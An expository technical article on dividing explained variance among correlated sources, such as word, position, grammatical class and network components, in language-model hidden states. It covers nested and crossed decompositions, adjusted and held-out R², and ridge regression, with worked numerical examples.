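# Dividing explained variance among correlated sources in neural networks

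## Explained variance and correlated sources in a hidden state

Variance decomposition methods divide the variation in a measured quantity among the variables that predict it. Ecologists, psychologists and economists developed most of these methods for data that they could observe but not control. Researchers who study language models do the same when they ask how much of the variation in a network's internal activity is associated with the current word, the word's position and the topic. The division has one answer if the predictors are uncorrelated, but in ordinary text and networks they are correlated, and several defensible rules give different answers from the same data.

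### The hidden state and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, it has 4,096 coordinates.

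Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work side by side, and each head moves information from the vectors of other tokens to the vector of the current one. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector that it receives. Both add to it, so that if x is the vector entering a layer, a the output of attention and f the output of the feed-forward part,

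x(next) = x + a + f.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and use it to describe the network. At any depth, the hidden state equals the token's embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. An attention layer's output is also a sum, with one term for each head. Textbooks usually describe this output as the heads' results stacked together and multiplied by one large matrix, which is equivalent because splitting the matrix into one block per head turns the product into that sum.

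The addition is exact, up to rounding. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a + f with the actual change in the residual stream and found a median relative error of about one part in ten million. The check needs 32-bit arithmetic because the change is the small difference between two large vectors, and at lower precision rounding error obscures it.

### What it means to explain variance

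Take a single coordinate of the hidden state and record it for many thousands of tokens. It varies. A source explains some of this variance if knowing the source helps to predict the coordinate, and R² measures how much it helps:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

If the coordinate has a variance of 4 and the predictions have a mean squared error of 3, R² is 0.25. Predictions no better than the overall mean give an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1. "Explain" refers only to prediction here, so a source can explain variance without causing any of it.

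For a whole population, *qshap* (2026), a paper on attributing R² in tree-based models, defines R² more cleanly as the variance of E[Y | X] divided by the variance of Y. Here E[Y | X] replaces each value of the target Y with the average of Y over all cases that share the same values of the sources X, so R² compares the spread of those averages with the spread of Y. Adding a source can never lower this R², because the best predictor can ignore the added source. Linear regression allows only weighted sums of the sources, but adding a source can't lower its R² either on the data used to fit it.

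A hidden state is a vector, so the squared differences in R² become squared distances. The numerator sums the squared distances between the hidden states and their predictions, and the denominator sums the squared distances between the hidden states and their mean. The resulting R² is the average of the separate coordinates' R² values, weighted by their variances. For example, if a state has two coordinates, one with variance 9 and R² 0.2 and the other with variance 1 and R² 0.9, the plain average is 0.55. The vector R² is only (1.8 + 0.9) / 10, or 0.27, because the badly predicted coordinate has most of the variance.

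Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, use the same squared lengths in small transformers that they trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence follows a hidden rule, called the task. They take each hidden state and subtract the mean of all states with the same position, task and current token. The remainder is the part that task and token don't explain. If its average squared length shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, task and token together determine the state. Few researchers will see the remainder nearly vanish in a large model with natural text.

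Explained variance measures how well properties predict the hidden state, whereas much work on language models uses probing, which predicts a property from the hidden state. A probe can detect a property easily even when that property accounts for little of the variance. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) found this in a speech model that they had trained further to recognise speakers. A probe could still identify speech sounds from the model's top layers with fair accuracy, but the sounds added almost nothing to a regression that reconstructed those layers from speaker, sound and acoustic features. Shares of one hidden state's variance are also on a common scale, unlike probe accuracies for different properties.

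### Properties of the text and components of the network

The things that might receive credit for this variance fall into two groups, and they behave differently.

Properties of the text include the current word, its grammatical category, its position and the topic. The researcher has to choose and measure them, and no list of them is complete, so some variance always stays unexplained. Components of the network are its attention heads, feed-forward parts and whole layers. Their outputs can be recorded, and together with the embedding they add up to the hidden state exactly. A regression that includes every component therefore has an R² of 1 by construction, and the only open question is how to divide that total among them.

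Correlations between text properties come from language itself. The clearest example is the link between a word's identity and its grammatical category, since many words occur almost exclusively in one category. Shen and colleagues measured this link with static word embeddings, which assign each word one vector regardless of context. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from these vectors with 62.8% accuracy, but a linear regression on the same vectors predicted a word's position in the sentence with an R² of only 0.012.

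That last figure probably understates the connection between word and position. Yu, Cong and colleagues (2016), in *The distribution of information content in English sentences*, counted words by position in nearly two million sentences of the British National Corpus. Very common words are overrepresented in the first position and rarer ones in the last. Word frequencies stay almost constant in between, where the hundred most frequent words make up about 48% of the text at every position. A straight line fitted across the whole sentence will mostly miss these differences because they occur at the two ends.

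Over longer stretches of text, words are correlated with topic. In *Towards the quantification of the semantic information encoded in written language*, Montemurro and Zanette (2009) traced individual words through Darwin's *Origin of Species*. "Instinct" occurs 69 times, nearly all of them in two parts of the book, while "for" occurs 1,123 times at a roughly even rate. Across 5,258 English books, they found that a word typically gives about 0.2 bits more information about which part of the book it comes from than it would in a shuffled copy of the text. So a regression that credits variance to topic is bound to include some of the effect of words like "instinct", and one that credits variance to those words is bound to include some of the effect of topic.

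Data can be arranged so that two text sources do not overlap. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the hidden states of GPT-2, Llama 2 and other models into four terms: an overall mean, an average effect of position, an average effect of the sequence that the token belongs to, and a remainder. They note that this resembles analysis of variance, the classical method for designed experiments. Every sequence supplies exactly one state at every position, so position carries no information about the sequence, and the squared lengths of the last three terms add up to the total variation. This balance would be lost if the current word replaced the sequence as a source, because a word such as "instinct" cannot be made to appear equally often at every position.

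Song and Zhong also found that the position and sequence effects point in nearly perpendicular directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05 in GPT-2 on one collection of web text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and negative for vectors that partly oppose each other. Sources can be correlated even when their effects are perpendicular. If long documents were always about law, length and topic could change the hidden state in perpendicular directions, and each would still predict the other's effect.

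Components are also correlated because each layer's input is a sum that includes the previous layer's output. When Elhage and colleagues call attention heads independent, they mean that the heads in a layer compute in parallel, not that their outputs are statistically unrelated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the two contributions partly oppose each other, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 on average and as low as −0.4. The exceptions are GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Models learn this pattern during training. In OLMo 7B, whose training checkpoints are public, there was no consistent trace of it 5% of the way through training, but it was emerging at 21%.

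*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports a similar opposition in GPT-2 Medium, where the token's embedding and the sum of everything the layers have added to it have a cosine of about −0.35.

The squared length of a sum of vectors in the residual stream depends on the angles between them as well as their individual lengths. For example, two contributions of length 1 with a cosine of −0.2 have a sum whose squared length is 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6. The 0.4 reduction depends on both contributions together, so a decomposition has no more reason to assign it to one layer than to the other. Variances follow the same arithmetic, with covariance across tokens in place of the cosine: Var(a + b) = Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(a, b).

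### An example with two sources

One target number and two sources are enough to show the full difficulty. Suppose the target is one coordinate of a hidden state and each source is a single score, such as the frequency of the current word, with all three rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The target correlates 0.6 with source 1 and 0.5 with source 2, and the sources correlate 0.5 with each other. These correlations are invented but not extreme.

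With one source in the regression, R² is the squared correlation: 0.6² = 0.36 for source 1 and 0.5² = 0.25 for source 2. With both, the regression needs two coefficients, b₁ and b₂. Least squares picks them so that the prediction has the same covariance with each source as the target has. Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so among the target and the sources, which all have variance 1, it equals the correlation. This gives two equations:

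b₁ + 0.5 b₂ = 0.6

0.5 b₁ + b₂ = 0.5

The solution is b₁ = 0.467 and b₂ = 0.267. The joint R² is the sum of each coefficient times its matching correlation: 0.467 × 0.6 + 0.267 × 0.5 = 0.413. The subset table lists R² for every subset of the sources. Its right-hand column gives the values for the same two sources if they were uncorrelated.

| Sources in the regression | R², sources correlate 0.5 | R², sources uncorrelated |
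|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| source 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| source 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| both | 0.413 | 0.61 |

The table doubles in size with each added source because p sources require 2^p regressions (*Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, 2026), so ten sources require 1,024.

In the right-hand column, the separate values add up to the joint one, so source 1's share is 0.36 and source 2's is 0.25. *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) lists four older measures of a source's importance: its squared correlation with the target, the rise in R² when it enters last, its squared coefficient, and its coefficient times its correlation. The four measures are equal when the sources are uncorrelated, but with a correlation of 0.5 they range from 0.163 to 0.36 for source 1.

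Grömping's algebra for two sources also shows why adding their separate values, 0.36 and 0.25, gives 0.61 instead of the joint value of 0.413. The variance of the joint prediction is the sum of b₁² = 0.218, b₂² = 0.071, and a cross term 2 × b₁ × b₂ × 0.5 = 0.124, which exists only because the sources are correlated. Source 1's separate value of 0.36 includes its own 0.218, the entire cross term, and 0.018 of source 2's own piece, which source 1 can account for because of the correlation. Source 2's value of 0.25 likewise includes its own 0.071, the entire cross term, and 0.054 of source 1's own piece. Adding the two values therefore counts the cross term and part of each source's own piece twice.

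Sources can be correlated even when their separate values add up to the joint value. Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025), in *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn*, give the condition under which this happens. In this example, the sources would need a correlation of 0.984. Correlation can also raise the joint value above the sum of the separate values, which statisticians call suppression. If the two sources correlated −0.2, they would jointly explain 0.760, while their separate values add up to 0.61.

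Three difficulties follow from the left-hand column. First, a source's credit depends on the order of entry: source 1 adds 0.36 if it enters first and 0.163 if it enters second. Second, some of the explained variance belongs to no single source, because either one would predict it. Third, a rule that forces the shares to add up to 0.413 has to divide that variance between the sources, and the resulting shares don't show that the division was a choice.

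### Where the problem came up before

Ecologists had to divide explained variance among correlated predictors when they tried to explain which species live where. Soil and climate vary with location, so environment and location predict much of the same variation. In psychometrics, the predictors were often correlated test scores. Research on schools faced a harder version of the problem, because good schools and advantaged families tend to occur together and both predict how well pupils do. Economists wanted to divide wage differences and income inequality among schooling, experience and other traits that tend to occur together in the same people.

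Researchers in these fields did not read each other's work much. Grömping traces one idea, averaging a source's contribution over all orders of entry, through a 1980 statistics textbook, a 1991 paper that named it hierarchical partitioning, psychologists' dominance analysis in 1993, and a 2001 version from game theory called the Shapley value.

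## Choosing the hidden state, its sources and the data

Every R² in the subset table depends on decisions made before the first regression. A researcher has to pick a layer and a token, decide how to add up variance across hundreds or thousands of coordinates, define the sources, and find text in which those sources vary. Any of these decisions can considerably change a source's share, even in the same network.

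### The layer and the token

The current token can explain less of a hidden state's variance in deeper layers. In *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) ran about 740,000 sentences from a corpus of books through six versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 and grouped the hidden states by token. In all six, the variance among uses of the same token grew with depth, relative to the variance between tokens. A token starts out with nearly the same embedding everywhere, and the layers then add information from the surrounding text.

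Tokens also differ from each other within one layer. The mean squared length of a set of vectors equals the squared length of their average plus their variance. In the sixth layer of BERT, the states for "once" and "winked" have almost the same mean squared length, 494 and 486, but their variances are 254 and 81. A share calculated over a whole text averages over such differences.

A token's position takes several layers to show up in the hidden state. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) took variants of the small model TinyLlama and averaged their hidden states at each position over many texts. After the first layer, only the first four or so positions had averages that stood apart from the rest. By the seventh layer, the averages differed from one position to the next across the whole text.

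Raw variances from different layers are hard to compare because hidden states grow through the network. Song and Zhong found that the average length of a hidden state in GPT-2 increases more than a hundredfold through the network. Shares of variance avoid this problem because the numerator and denominator grow together.

After choosing a token, a researcher must also decide whether to label its hidden state with the word just read or the next word. Both labels are possible because, in a model that reads from left to right, the state depends on the current token and everything before it, and the model uses that state to predict the next token. The two labels lead to different shares of explained variance.

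### High-variance dimensions

The vector R² weights each coordinate by its variance, so a few coordinates that vary far more than the others can dominate it. Trained transformers tend to have such coordinates.

Suppose a hidden state has 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, and three of them have a variance of 1,000 while the other 765 have a variance of 1. Those three account for 3,000 of the total variance of 3,765, or 80%. If position predicts 90% of the variance of those three coordinates and 5% of the variance of each of the others, it explains (2,700 + 38) / 3,765, or 73%, of the total variance, compared with 5% when the three coordinates are excluded.

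A common remedy is to standardise by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every coordinate then has a variance of 1, so the vector R² becomes the plain average of the coordinates' R² values, which is 5.3% in this example.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested how much this matters. They standardised the hidden states of six language models, averaged them for each word as a noun and as a verb, and divided the variation across these averages among its sources. They then repeated the calculation without standardising. In three models trained on BabyLM, a small corpus of the kind of language available to children, the share of grammatical class changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. In Pythia 1.4B, trained on a much larger and more varied corpus, that share was 8.6% with standardising and 12.4% without. The share of the interaction between word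 and class in the same model changed little, at 24.2% with standardising and 23.8% without, so the effect of high-variance dimensions on a share depends on both the model and the source.

Coordinates of extreme size can also disrupt results that hold elsewhere. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports a relation between the spread of hidden states and the amount of context needed to choose among similar tokens. At the final layer, the relation held in three of four models but not in GPT-2, whose last layer has a few such coordinates.

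Standardising has its own weakness, because the result depends on the choice of coordinate axes. In the earlier example, the two coordinates had variances of 9 and 1 and R² values of 0.2 and 0.9, which gave a vector R² of 0.27. Standardising raises it to 0.55. But if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the axes are rotated by 45 degrees before standardising, each new coordinate has a variance of 5. Standardising then divides both by the same number, and R² stays at 0.27. The summed variance does not depend on the axes, because rotating them leaves every distance unchanged.

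A third option is to measure variance in what the model computes from the state. Houghton and colleagues compared shares in the final hidden state with shares in the output scores, one per vocabulary token, which the model obtains by multiplying the state by a large matrix. That matrix amplifies some directions more than others. In the largest BabyLM model, the noun–verb distinction's share was 4.9% in the hidden state and 12.3% in the scores. The scores are probably the better target for questions about what the model predicts, but for questions about the state itself, it seems safest to report both the raw and the standardised share.

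### Nested, crossed and correlated sources

Two sources are nested if the value of one fixes the value of the other. For example, token is nested in category if each token belongs to exactly one category. Sources are crossed if every value of one occurs with every value of the other, and a crossed design is balanced if all combinations occur equally often. Position and sequence are crossed and balanced when all sequences have the same length.

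Most pairs of sources in ordinary text are correlated and fit neither description. A word and its part of speech are one example, since "walk" can be a noun or a verb but "the" is never a verb.

The relation between two sources partly depends on how the researcher defines them. For example, word and grammatical class are nested if the researcher labels each word with its most frequent class, but partly crossed if they label each use of a word separately.

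How finely a source is defined also affects how much variance it explains. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues hid a string of matching brackets among random tokens and trained a small transformer on the combined sequence. The number of brackets still open at a given point left 58% to 84% of the hidden-state variance unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets up to that point left about 3%. The number is nested in the sequence because the sequence determines it. A researcher who had tested only the number would have concluded that brackets explain less than half of the variance.

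### Nested sources and the law of total variance

For nested sources, the variance splits exactly, even in unbalanced text. Let h be a hidden state, μ the average of all states, m(k) the average for category k, and m(t) the average for token t. Any state's deviation from the overall average is the sum of three steps:

h − μ = [h − m(t)] + [m(t) − m(k)] + [m(k) − μ]

Squaring the length of both sides and averaging over all states produces three squared terms and three cross terms. The cross terms are all zero. Within one token, h − m(t) averages to zero while the other two brackets stay constant, so its products with them average to zero too. Within one category, m(t) − m(k) averages to zero over the states while m(k) − μ stays constant. What remains is the law of total variance, applied twice:

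total variance = variance within tokens + variance of token averages within categories + variance of category averages

An invented example has one coordinate and four equally common tokens. The two tokens in category A have averages of 1 and 3, the two in category B have averages of 5 and 7, and the uses of each token have a variance of 4 around its average. The category averages are 2 and 6, and the overall average is 4. Of the total variance of 9, category accounts for 4, tokens within categories for 1, and uses within tokens for 4.

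The split is exact, but by convention the law counts the coarser source first and assigns it any variance the two sources share. Category therefore gets 4/9 of the variance and token identity only 1/9, although token identity alone would predict 5/9. If token identity were counted first, category would add nothing, because the token determines the category.

Abrahao applied this three-level split to 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using Wikipedia text in sequences of 512 tokens. Abrahao took each state from the second-to-last layer, labeled it with the next token, and used k-means clustering to sort the tokens into ten categories by their average states.

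In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance lay within tokens. Token identity within a category accounted for 4% to 11%, and category for 4% to 12%. The remaining model, GPT-2 XL, had 69% within tokens and 28% between categories. Abrahao treats it as a degenerate case because its category averages lie almost along a single line. The results barely changed when the number of different tokens rose from about 500 to about 25,000, or when the text came from a different corpus. There was no consistent trend with model size.

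The shares change during training, so a share measured at one checkpoint can't represent all of it. In most Pythia models, the category share peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, fell to about 6%, and then partly recovered.

The split between category and identity deserves less weight than the 79% to 91%. Adding categories moves variance from identity to category, and with one category per token, identity would have none left. The algorithm also forms its categories from the same averages whose variance it then divides, so it finds groups even where none exist. When Abrahao ran it on random points with the same overall spread as the token averages, the random clusters reached 57% to 92% of the real clusters' separation. Grammatical categories, which don't depend on the hidden states, gave a similar overall division.

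Abrahao describes the variance within tokens as stored context, but the measurement shows only that the identity of the next token does not predict this variance. The variance includes the effects of position, topic and the word the model has just read.

### Crossed sources and the two-way decomposition

Crossed sources need a different split, because neither is a finer version of the other. Suppose that the sources are word and grammatical class, and let m(w, c) be the average state for word w used in class c. This average can be written as

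m(w, c) = μ + α(w) + β(c) + γ(w, c)

Here μ is the grand mean, the average over all combinations of word and class. The word effect α(w) is the average for word w across classes, minus μ. The class effect β(c) is the average for class c across words, minus μ. The interaction γ(w, c) is what remains, and it is zero if being a verb changes every word's state in the same way.

Take one coordinate, two words and two classes, with these invented averages:

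| | Noun | Verb | Word average |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| run | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Class average | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The word effects are −3 and +3, and the class effects are −2 and +2. For "walk" as a noun, adding the effects to the overall average gives 6 − 3 − 2 = 1, but the actual average is 2, so the interaction is +1. The other three interactions are −1, −1 and +1. The mean squares of the three parts are 9, 4 and 1, and their sum, 14, equals the variance of the four averages.

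The squares add up because the cross terms are zero. The word effects and the class effects each average to zero. In a balanced sample, each word effect occurs equally often with each class effect, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages, which is zero. The interaction averages to zero for every word and for every class, so its cross terms are also zero.

The first of these steps fails when the sample is unbalanced. For example, the four averages could stay the same while four of every ten uses are "walk" as a noun, one is "walk" as a verb, one is "run" as a noun and four are "run" as a verb.

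| | Balanced sample | Unbalanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the averages | 14 | 20.84 |
| Share that word predicts alone | 64% | 85% |
| Share that class predicts alone | 29% | 69% |
| Sum of the two | 93% | 154% |

Only the frequencies have changed. The network responds to each word and class as before, so a regression on both sources would still give effects of ±3 and ±2. The sum is 93% in the balanced sample, where the interaction accounts for the other 7%. It exceeds 100% in the unbalanced sample because "walk" is now usually a noun, so each source predicts much of the other's effect.

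Uses of the same word in the same class also differ from one another, which adds a fourth term, the variance within each combination of word and class. A researcher needs several hidden states for every combination to separate this term from the interaction.

### Balanced designs in practice

In an early example from language models, Song and Zhong (2023) split hidden states by position and sequence. Their balanced design has only one state per combination, so the remainder mixes the interaction between position and sequence with everything else that varies, including the current word.

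Their figures for the size of the position effect are ratios of two operator norms, not shares of variance. They average 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2, both on web text. An operator norm measures how far a set of vectors extends in its strongest direction. The ratio therefore ignores all other directions, and it compares lengths, whereas a variance share compares squared lengths. An effect concentrated in one high-variance direction could have a ratio near 1 and still account for a modest part of the total variance.

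Yan and colleagues could balance their design because they generated the sequences themselves, each from one of three hidden tasks. In the simplest version, a task is a biased six-sided die and the sequence is a series of rolls. In another, a task is a Markov chain, a table of next-token probabilities for each current token. They collected 1,024 sequences per task, averaged the hidden states for each combination of task and current token, and gave every combination the same weight.

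At the end of the sequence, task and token together left at most 2.5% of the variance unexplained at any layer in the dice experiment and at most 7.1% in the Markov one. The interaction's share of the variance between combinations never exceeded 1.3% for dice. For Markov chains, it was below 0.1% after the first layer, 12.5% after the fourth and 51% after the sixth and last.

This may be because the best prediction for dice depends only on which die is in use, while for Markov chains it depends on the combination of table and current token. A network that computes the Markov prediction therefore has to represent that combination somewhere. A third experiment, in which the network had to multiply a set of weights by the current input, fits this pattern. The interaction there rose from below 0.1% to 11.7% in the later layers.

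Yan and colleagues interpret the Markov result differently. When they added the network's own output scores to a regression on task and token, the scores accounted for almost all of the interaction in the late layers. They conclude that the interaction is not a genuine one between task and token. This seems too strong, because the correct scores for a Markov chain themselves depend on the combination of task and token. The regression therefore shows that the interaction serves to produce the scores, but not that it is absent. The model also computes the scores from its last hidden state, so they would predict that state well in any case.

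Houghton and colleagues worked with natural text, which is harder. They took six collections of English sentences with grammatical labels and selected words that occur at least ten times as a noun and at least ten times as a verb. They also selected nouns that occur at least ten times as a subject and at least ten times as an object. They then split the average states into a word effect, a class effect and an interaction.

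An average over only ten or twenty uses of each combination differs from the true average by some random error. Squaring the estimate turns that error into extra variance, most of which would end up in the interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore divided the uses of each word into two halves, estimated each effect once from each half, and multiplied the two estimates instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages to zero. Held-out estimation in regression relies on the same idea.

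The method was checked on artificial data before it was applied to language models. The most direct test used vectors with word, class and interaction effects of known size. With 24 observations per combination, a true interaction of 10.0% was estimated at about 10.1%, and when there was no interaction, the method detected one in roughly 5% of runs, which is the error rate it allows.

They also trained small networks on artificial languages with 60 words and four classes, where each word occurred equally often in each class. When the language had no interaction, networks with a standard nonlinear layer still developed a detectable one in 45% of the runs, although it was usually below 1%. Purely linear networks can't develop one. A small interaction in a hidden state may therefore come from the network's architecture rather than the language.

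At the deepest layer of the six language models, the word effect made up 66% to 85% of the variation among the noun and verb averages. Class made up 5% to 10%, and the interaction about 10% to 24%. For subjects and objects, the interaction was smaller, at 5% to 9%. In both cases, the interaction was nearly absent at the embedding layer and increased with depth.

These percentages leave out the variation among uses of the same word in the same class, which makes up 72% of the hidden state's total variance in Pythia 1.4B. When the shares are measured against that total, the word effect falls from 67% to 18.8%, the class effect from 8.6% to 2.4% and the interaction from 24% to 6.8%. Both sets of figures are correct, but a share of variance is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

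### Two meanings of identity

Abrahao and Houghton and colleagues both analysed Pythia models and both report how much of the hidden state depends on a word's identity. Their figures differ by a factor of two to four:

| Model | Next token, within its category (Abrahao) | Next token, category included (Abrahao) | Word being read, noun–verb sample (Houghton and colleagues) | Word being read, subject–object sample (Houghton and colleagues) |
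|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 9.0% | 20.3% | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Pythia 410M | 6.4% | 16.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 6.2% | 14.4% | 18.8% | 24.9% |

The two studies label the same hidden state with different words. Houghton and colleagues use the word that the model is reading, while Abrahao uses the next word. For the state at "a" in "She went for a walk", Houghton and colleagues would use the label "a" and Abrahao would use "walk".

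A model that reads from left to right has the current word as input but can only predict the next one. Its state at "a" is therefore exactly the same in "She went for a walk" and "She went for a run", yet when states are grouped by the next word, one copy goes into the group for "walk" and the other into the group for "run". Cases like this pull the group averages together and reduce the variance between them. The effect of the current word, here "a", counts as variation within the groups. The 79% to 91% that Abrahao attributes to context and the 56% to 72% that Houghton and colleagues attribute to it are therefore also different quantities.

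The rest of the gap comes from differences in the studies' methods and data. Abrahao subtracts the category averages before measuring identity, whereas the word effect in a crossed design includes everything a word's uses have in common. Adding the category share back, as in the table, brings the figures for Pythia 160M close together. The studies also used different layers and texts, and only Houghton and colleagues standardised the coordinates. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes.

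### What a balanced sample leaves out

Few words qualify for a balanced design. The sentences that Houghton and colleagues searched contain 706,323 words, but only 78 word forms occur ten times as both noun and verb, and only 49 occur ten times as both subject and object. Words that belong to a single class, such as "the", cannot be included at all, because no amount of text would separate the effect of the word from the effect of its class.

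The 78 words are unusual because each can be a noun or a verb. Most words largely determine their class, and the selection removes this overlap between word and class. The calculation also gives a word's noun and verb uses equal weight, even if one is much rarer in ordinary English. The result therefore describes a balanced sample of flexible words. The earlier example with "walk" and "run" shows how far such shares of explained variance can be from those in text with natural frequencies.

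Balancing two sources also doesn't remove their correlations with a third. Nouns and verbs follow different words, as in "the walk" and "to walk", so the preceding text is still correlated with class. Houghton and colleagues predicted each state from the one before it to estimate how much of the interaction the preceding text could explain, and found 8% to 21%, depending on the model and the grammatical distinction. This is reassuring about their result, but the balanced design alone could not have shown it.

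Adding the third source to the design quickly becomes impractical. With ten ranges of position and five topics, each word would have 50 combinations per class. Ten uses of each combination would require 500 noun uses and 500 verb uses of every word, but a typical word in the noun–verb sample has 18 of each. Generated sequences like those of Yan and colleagues avoid this limit, but they are not natural language. To divide the explained variance among word, class, position and topic in ordinary text, a researcher has to accept that these sources are correlated and fit a separate model for each subset of them.

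## Estimating explained variance for every subset of sources

Three correlations were enough to fill the subset table in the earlier example because each of the two sources was a single score. Real sources rarely are. The current word enters a regression as a block of indicator columns, one for each distinct word in the sample, with a 1 in the column for the word that occurs and 0 in the rest. Position might need only five columns. Each block enters or leaves the regression as a whole, so the table for word and position still has four rows, but the regression on both has thousands of coefficients. Estimating that many coefficients from limited text distorts R².

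### Why raw R² favours sources with many columns

Least squares fits both real and chance patterns. In any finite sample, a column of random numbers correlates slightly with the target, which reduces the regression's errors on that sample. If m columns have no real relation to the target, their expected R² over n independent tokens is m/(n − 1). With 10,001 tokens, the expected R² is 0.0005 for five such columns and 0.30 for 3,000 columns.

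Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, had to rule out this effect when they regressed a small transformer's hidden states on indicators for 63 variables at once. They had trained the transformer on artificial sentences, each generated from a tree of these variables, with 32 possible values per variable. A variable with v values and no real effect appears to explain about (v − 1)/P of the residual variance, where P is the number of sentences. For 32 values and 262,144 sentences, that is about 0.01%. They compared the results with those from a quarter as many sentences, where a share due only to noise would be four times as large, and reported only shares that differed by less than a factor of two between the two samples.

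With less data, the usual remedy is adjusted R², which corrects for the number of columns:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − m − 1)

The table applies it to invented R² values from 10,001 tokens.

| Sources in the regression | Columns | Raw R² | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| word | 3,000 | 0.440 | 0.200 |
| position | 5 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| both | 3,005 | 0.500 | 0.285 |

The correction removes more than half of the word's R² and almost none of position's. It also raises position's last-in share from 0.060 to 0.085. The 3,000 word columns can fit about 30% of any variation by chance, including variation that position would otherwise explain, which leaves less for position when it enters last. Raw R² therefore overstates the variance explained by the source with many columns and understates the unique variance of the source with few.

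Peres-Neto, Legendre and Dray (2006) showed that raw R², which ecologists had used for years to divide variation between environment and location, gives biased fractions. Legendre (2008) reports in *Studying beta diversity* that adjusted R² recovered the true contributions without bias in the 2006 simulations, both for normally distributed data and for suitably transformed species counts. The target in such studies is a table with one column per species, and its R² is the same ratio of summed squares as the vector R² of a hidden state. Legendre recommends adjusting the R² of each subset before subtracting, because the adjustment formula does not apply directly to the increase in R² from adding a source after others.

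Adjusted R² requires more tokens than columns and assumes that the tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how similar hidden states remain as the distance between two tokens in the same text grows. In Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, the similarity faded more slowly in deeper layers. Ten thousand tokens from ten documents therefore contain much less information than ten thousand independent tokens would. The problem is worst for a source such as topic, which may be constant throughout a document. If each of the ten documents had its own topic, the regression would attribute every difference between the documents to topic.

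### Scoring on held-out documents

A more general solution is to fit the regression on some documents and score it on others. This held-out R² uses the same formula, but the errors come from the new documents and the baseline is the mean of the training documents. Chance patterns in the training documents do not recur in new ones, so on average they can't raise this score.

The split into training and test sets has to keep each document whole. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of splitting passages by using the hidden states of GPT-2 XL to predict brain scans of people reading short passages, with one scan per sentence. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the two sets at random, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. The early and late layers predicted best with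 that split, but the middle layers predicted best when passages were kept whole. Across layers, the scores from the two kinds of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments.

They then built features with no linguistic content, encoding only which sentences came from the same passage and how close together they were. Under the random split, these features outperformed GPT-2 XL and accounted for 82% and 63% of what it explained. The target in these experiments was brain activity, but hidden states are also similar within a document. Since that similarity lasts longer in deeper layers, splitting by token probably inflates R² more there and could distort comparisons between layers.

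The whole subset table can come from one procedure:

1. Divide the documents into five groups, called folds, and set one aside.
2. Fit a regression for every subset of sources on the other four folds. Choose any settings, such as the penalties described below, by a further split within those four.
3. Predict the hidden states in the fold that was set aside, and record the squared errors for each subset.
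4. Do the same for the other folds, then add up the errors and calculate a single R² per subset.
5. Repeat everything with new random folds and average the results.

All subsets must use the same folds. Otherwise, a difference between two R² values could come from a difference in the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) follows most of these steps. It predicts brain activity from features of a language model, holds out six or seven whole stories at a time, and chooses the penalty separately for each subset.

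*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) distinguishes between noise from how documents are assigned to folds and noise from which documents were sampled. The repetition in step 5 reduces only the first kind, and only more documents can reduce the second.

Held-out scoring has its own bias, against large sources. It measures how much a model trained on the available text can predict, which is less than the source would explain with unlimited text. In the example above, the 3,000 word columns have a true R² of about 0.20. If they were normally distributed, ordinary least squares trained on the 10,001 tokens would have a held-out R² of about −0.14, meaning it would predict worse than the average.

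### Ridge and banded ridge regression

Ridge regression reduces this loss by keeping the coefficients small. Instead of the squared errors alone, it minimises

squared errors + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

where λ is a penalty that the researcher chooses by trying a range of values on validation data. For standardised, uncorrelated columns, ridge multiplies each least-squares coefficient by n/(n + λ). For correlated columns, it shrinks most strongly along the directions in which the data vary least, where least squares is least reliable.

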